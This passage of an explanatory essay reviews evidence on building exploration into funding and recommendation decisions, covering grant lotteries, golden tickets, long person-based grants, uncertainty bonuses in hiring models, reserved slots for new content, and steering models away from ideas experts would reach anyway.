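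Lotteries also let a funder compare winners and losers fairly later, because the two groups are alike on average. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues made this comparison in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, using a lottery among shortlisted applicants in New Zealand and following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. A funder that drew lots among applications its adviser had ranked differently could likewise check whether the ranking predicted later results.

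### Letting one reviewer insist

A golden ticket lets a reviewer pick one proposal for funding, whatever the other reviewers think. Feliciani (2026) explains in *Wildcard in the review panel* that reviewers are meant to use it for risky, innovative or niche work that they find particularly promising. According to the Danish Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process*, three panel members independently rate each anonymous application, and each panel member has one decisive vote. The foundation tries to fund every application that receives such a vote, after checking the applicants' CVs.

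The ticket helps proposals that divide opinion. If each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of loving a proposal, the chance that at least one does is 66%, while the chance that at least two do is only 22%. There should be many such proposals, since most disagreement between reviewers comes from how particular people respond to particular proposals. But a single enthusiast can be wrong, and a reviewer who loves two proposals can use the ticket on only one. CFA's *A study of the influence of blind peer review* describes a plan to study the Villum scheme, including the tickets, but does not yet give results.

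The "la Caixa" Foundation already uses a weaker version of the golden ticket alongside AI, since one reviewer's doubt is enough to return a flagged proposal to full review. This takes a few more reviews, whereas a golden ticket would commit the foundation to a grant.

### Funding people, and questions that are not ready

A funder can also stop choosing topics and give researchers long grants to use as they see fit. The best-known evidence comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (2011) by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, which the blog Nintil examines in detail. The paper compares 73 investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, with 393 scientists who had won early-career prizes and held ordinary NIH funding. The median HHMI investigator keeps this support for 16 years, and the institute phases out funding over two years if it doesn't renew.

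Azoulay and colleagues estimated that HHMI support raised a scientist's output by 39% and the number of papers in the most cited 1% by 96%. HHMI investigators also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, and their work used more novel keywords. One would expect both more hits and more flops from scientists who explore.

The size of the effect is doubtful, because HHMI did not assign the grants at random. Its investigators already had 2.28 times as many top-1% papers as the comparison group before their appointment, and 2.65 times as many by the end of their careers. Azoulay and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but Nintil doubts that any adjustment could fully correct for them. The investigators were also a small elite appointed between 1993 and 1995, so the result may not hold for a larger or more ordinary group.

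Choosing people by their record also relies on a proxy. Trattner and LaRosa ask how a researcher can build the record that such a system rewards. In a Dutch study they cite, early-career applicants who narrowly won a grant received more than twice as much funding over the next eight years as those who narrowly lost, despite nearly identical scores. Better research made possible by the first grant did not explain the gap.

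Trattner and LaRosa propose limited preparation grants for questions that can't yet compete, judged by how much uncertainty they resolve. Suppose a project costs £500,000 and would be worth £2 million, but only if someone can build a dataset, which has a 20% chance of being possible. The project's expected worth is £400,000, so a sensible panel rejects it. If a £20,000 grant could settle whether the dataset is possible, the funder would expect to gain

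0.2 × (£2,000,000 − £500,000) − £20,000 = £280,000

No funder has reported results from such a scheme. The Dutch study suggests that preparation grants could themselves become a credential that helps their winners for reasons unrelated to the work. Trattner and LaRosa also point to the James Lind Alliance, which brings patients, carers and clinicians together to decide which unanswered questions about health matter most. Studies of those questions still have to meet the usual standards of evidence.

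None of these schemes was designed to counterbalance an AI adviser, and their results come from systems in which people did the ranking. The evidence for changing the adviser itself is more direct.

### Building exploration into the adviser

Choosing at random wastes some picks on options that are plainly hopeless. A more selective method, the upper confidence bound, ranks each option by

estimate + c × uncertainty

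where c sets how much the system values learning. With c = 1, a topic with an estimated 25% chance of success and an uncertainty of 10 points scores 35. It beats a topic with an estimate of 30% and an uncertainty of 3 points.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested this on a large company's past records of whom to interview for professional jobs.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Share whom the company goes on to hire | Share who are Black or Hispanic |
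|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| A model that picks the highest estimates | 32% | 4.2% |
| A model that adds a bonus for uncertainty | 27% | 24.3% |

The exploring model chose more varied candidates, even though diversity wasn't one of its goals, because it had the least data on groups that the company had seldom interviewed. Its hiring rate was five percentage points lower than that of the model that only exploited. These results are estimates because the company never used either model. Li and colleagues had to infer how people the company never interviewed would have done from similar people it did interview. They also measured success mainly by whether the company hired someone, which partly reflects the company's own preferences.

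Google has tried exploration on a live system. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Fresh Content Needs More Attention*, reserved one slot in a large platform's recommendations for new or little-seen items. Once enough people had watched an item, it left the slot and competed with everything else. Over a month, total viewing time fell by 0.12%, while viewing of small providers' items rose by 5.5%. Providers also uploaded more.

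An ordinary trial would miss most of the benefit of a reserved slot, because if the slot helps a video succeed, people in the comparison group will soon see it too. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, therefore divided the videos as well as the users, so that each group of users saw only its own set. After three months, about 50% more videos had become successful after leaving the reserved slots, and this held for both modest and huge successes. In a separate trial, removing part of the catalogue at random reduced the number of satisfied daily users, and the loss grew over four weeks. Su and colleagues predicted satisfaction from survey answers, so the system's success depended partly on what people said they valued, not just on what they watched.

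This is the strongest evidence for any reserve, though it comes from a company studying its own product and concerns showing finished videos to viewers. An adviser such as Ask Studio could reserve one of its suggestions for a subject with little data, but we don't know whether video makers would follow that suggestion or benefit from it.

### Rewarding variety and avoiding the crowd

A designer can also reward variety directly. One common method builds a list one item at a time and scores each candidate by

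predicted value − λ × similarity to the items already on the list

Suppose a woodworker's list has a video about chairs. Another chair video has a predicted value of 0.85 and a similarity of 0.9, while a video about boxes has a predicted value of 0.70 and a similarity of 0.2. The adviser picks the boxes video next if λ is above about 0.21. But if λ is above 1, it prefers a poor idea with a predicted value of 0.50 and no similarity to chairs. The adviser is then rewarding difference for its own sake, though its list would score very well on any measure of variety.

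In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, Sourati and Evans (2023) steer a model away from ideas that scientists are likely to reach by themselves. They draw on the work of the information scientist Don Swanson. One group of papers linked Raynaud's disorder, a circulation problem, to thick blood, and a separate group reported that fish oil thins blood. Swanson connected the two findings and suggested fish oil as a treatment, which nobody in either field had been in a position to do.

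Sourati and Evans built a network of papers, their authors, and the materials and properties they mention. If many authors connect a material to a property, somebody will probably soon test whether the material has it. The model combines this with a measure of plausibility drawn from the text of earlier papers, in effect as

(1 − |β|) × plausibility + β × distance from the experts

The parameter β controls whether the model imitates scientists (negative values) or avoids them (positive values). At zero, only plausibility counts. The model used only papers published before a cutoff year, usually 2001, so Sourati and Evans could see what scientists did next. As β rose, scientists were less likely to reach the model's hypotheses, and generally took longer when they did. Yet the hypotheses' scientific promise, as scored by physical theory or protein data, held up until β was nearly 0.4. They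 were most consistently promising when β was between 0.2 and 0.3.

Those scores stood in for new experiments, and theory can be wrong about the materials that nobody has tried. The method also covers only pairs of a material and a property, which are much simpler than most research questions. And if twenty laboratories ran the same model with the same β, they would all avoid the pairs that other researchers favor and end up working on the same new ones. C3S2's *The Thrill of Surprise*, from Evans's group, proposes using predictive models more generally to identify what they would not predict.

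### What a reserve costs

A reserve spends money on prospects that look weaker beforehand. The loss in expected value depends on how good the adviser is. If its signal correlates with value at 0.5 and it picks the top 5%, the picks average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing a tenth of the picks by lottery from the whole pool lowers this average to 0.93. Drawing that tenth from the half the adviser rates higher lowers it only to 0.97, but the funder then learns nothing about the other half. With a correlation of 0.2, a lottery over the whole pool lowers the average from 0.41 to 0.37. A reserve therefore sacrifices the least value when the adviser is weakest, which is also when there is most to discover.

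The harder problem may be explaining a lottery to someone who spent weeks on an application. *Sceptics and champions* (Davies and Ingram, 2025) studied participants' views of a partly random allocation of money for improving research culture, and its title suggests how widely those views ranged. However, the British Academy's chief executive reported that one unexpected benefit of its lottery was greater acceptance among rejected applicants. Perhaps people accept bad luck more easily than a judgement that their work was slightly worse, particularly when reviewers can't reliably detect such small differences.

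The eight measures UKRI announced in September 2026 don't include a lottery. Its trial of AI on past applications will have no outcomes for projects that UKRI turned down. UKRI could start to collect those outcomes by funding a few applications at random from those that both the AI and the reviewers would reject, but it would have to defend each grant to the applicants who scored higher and got nothing.
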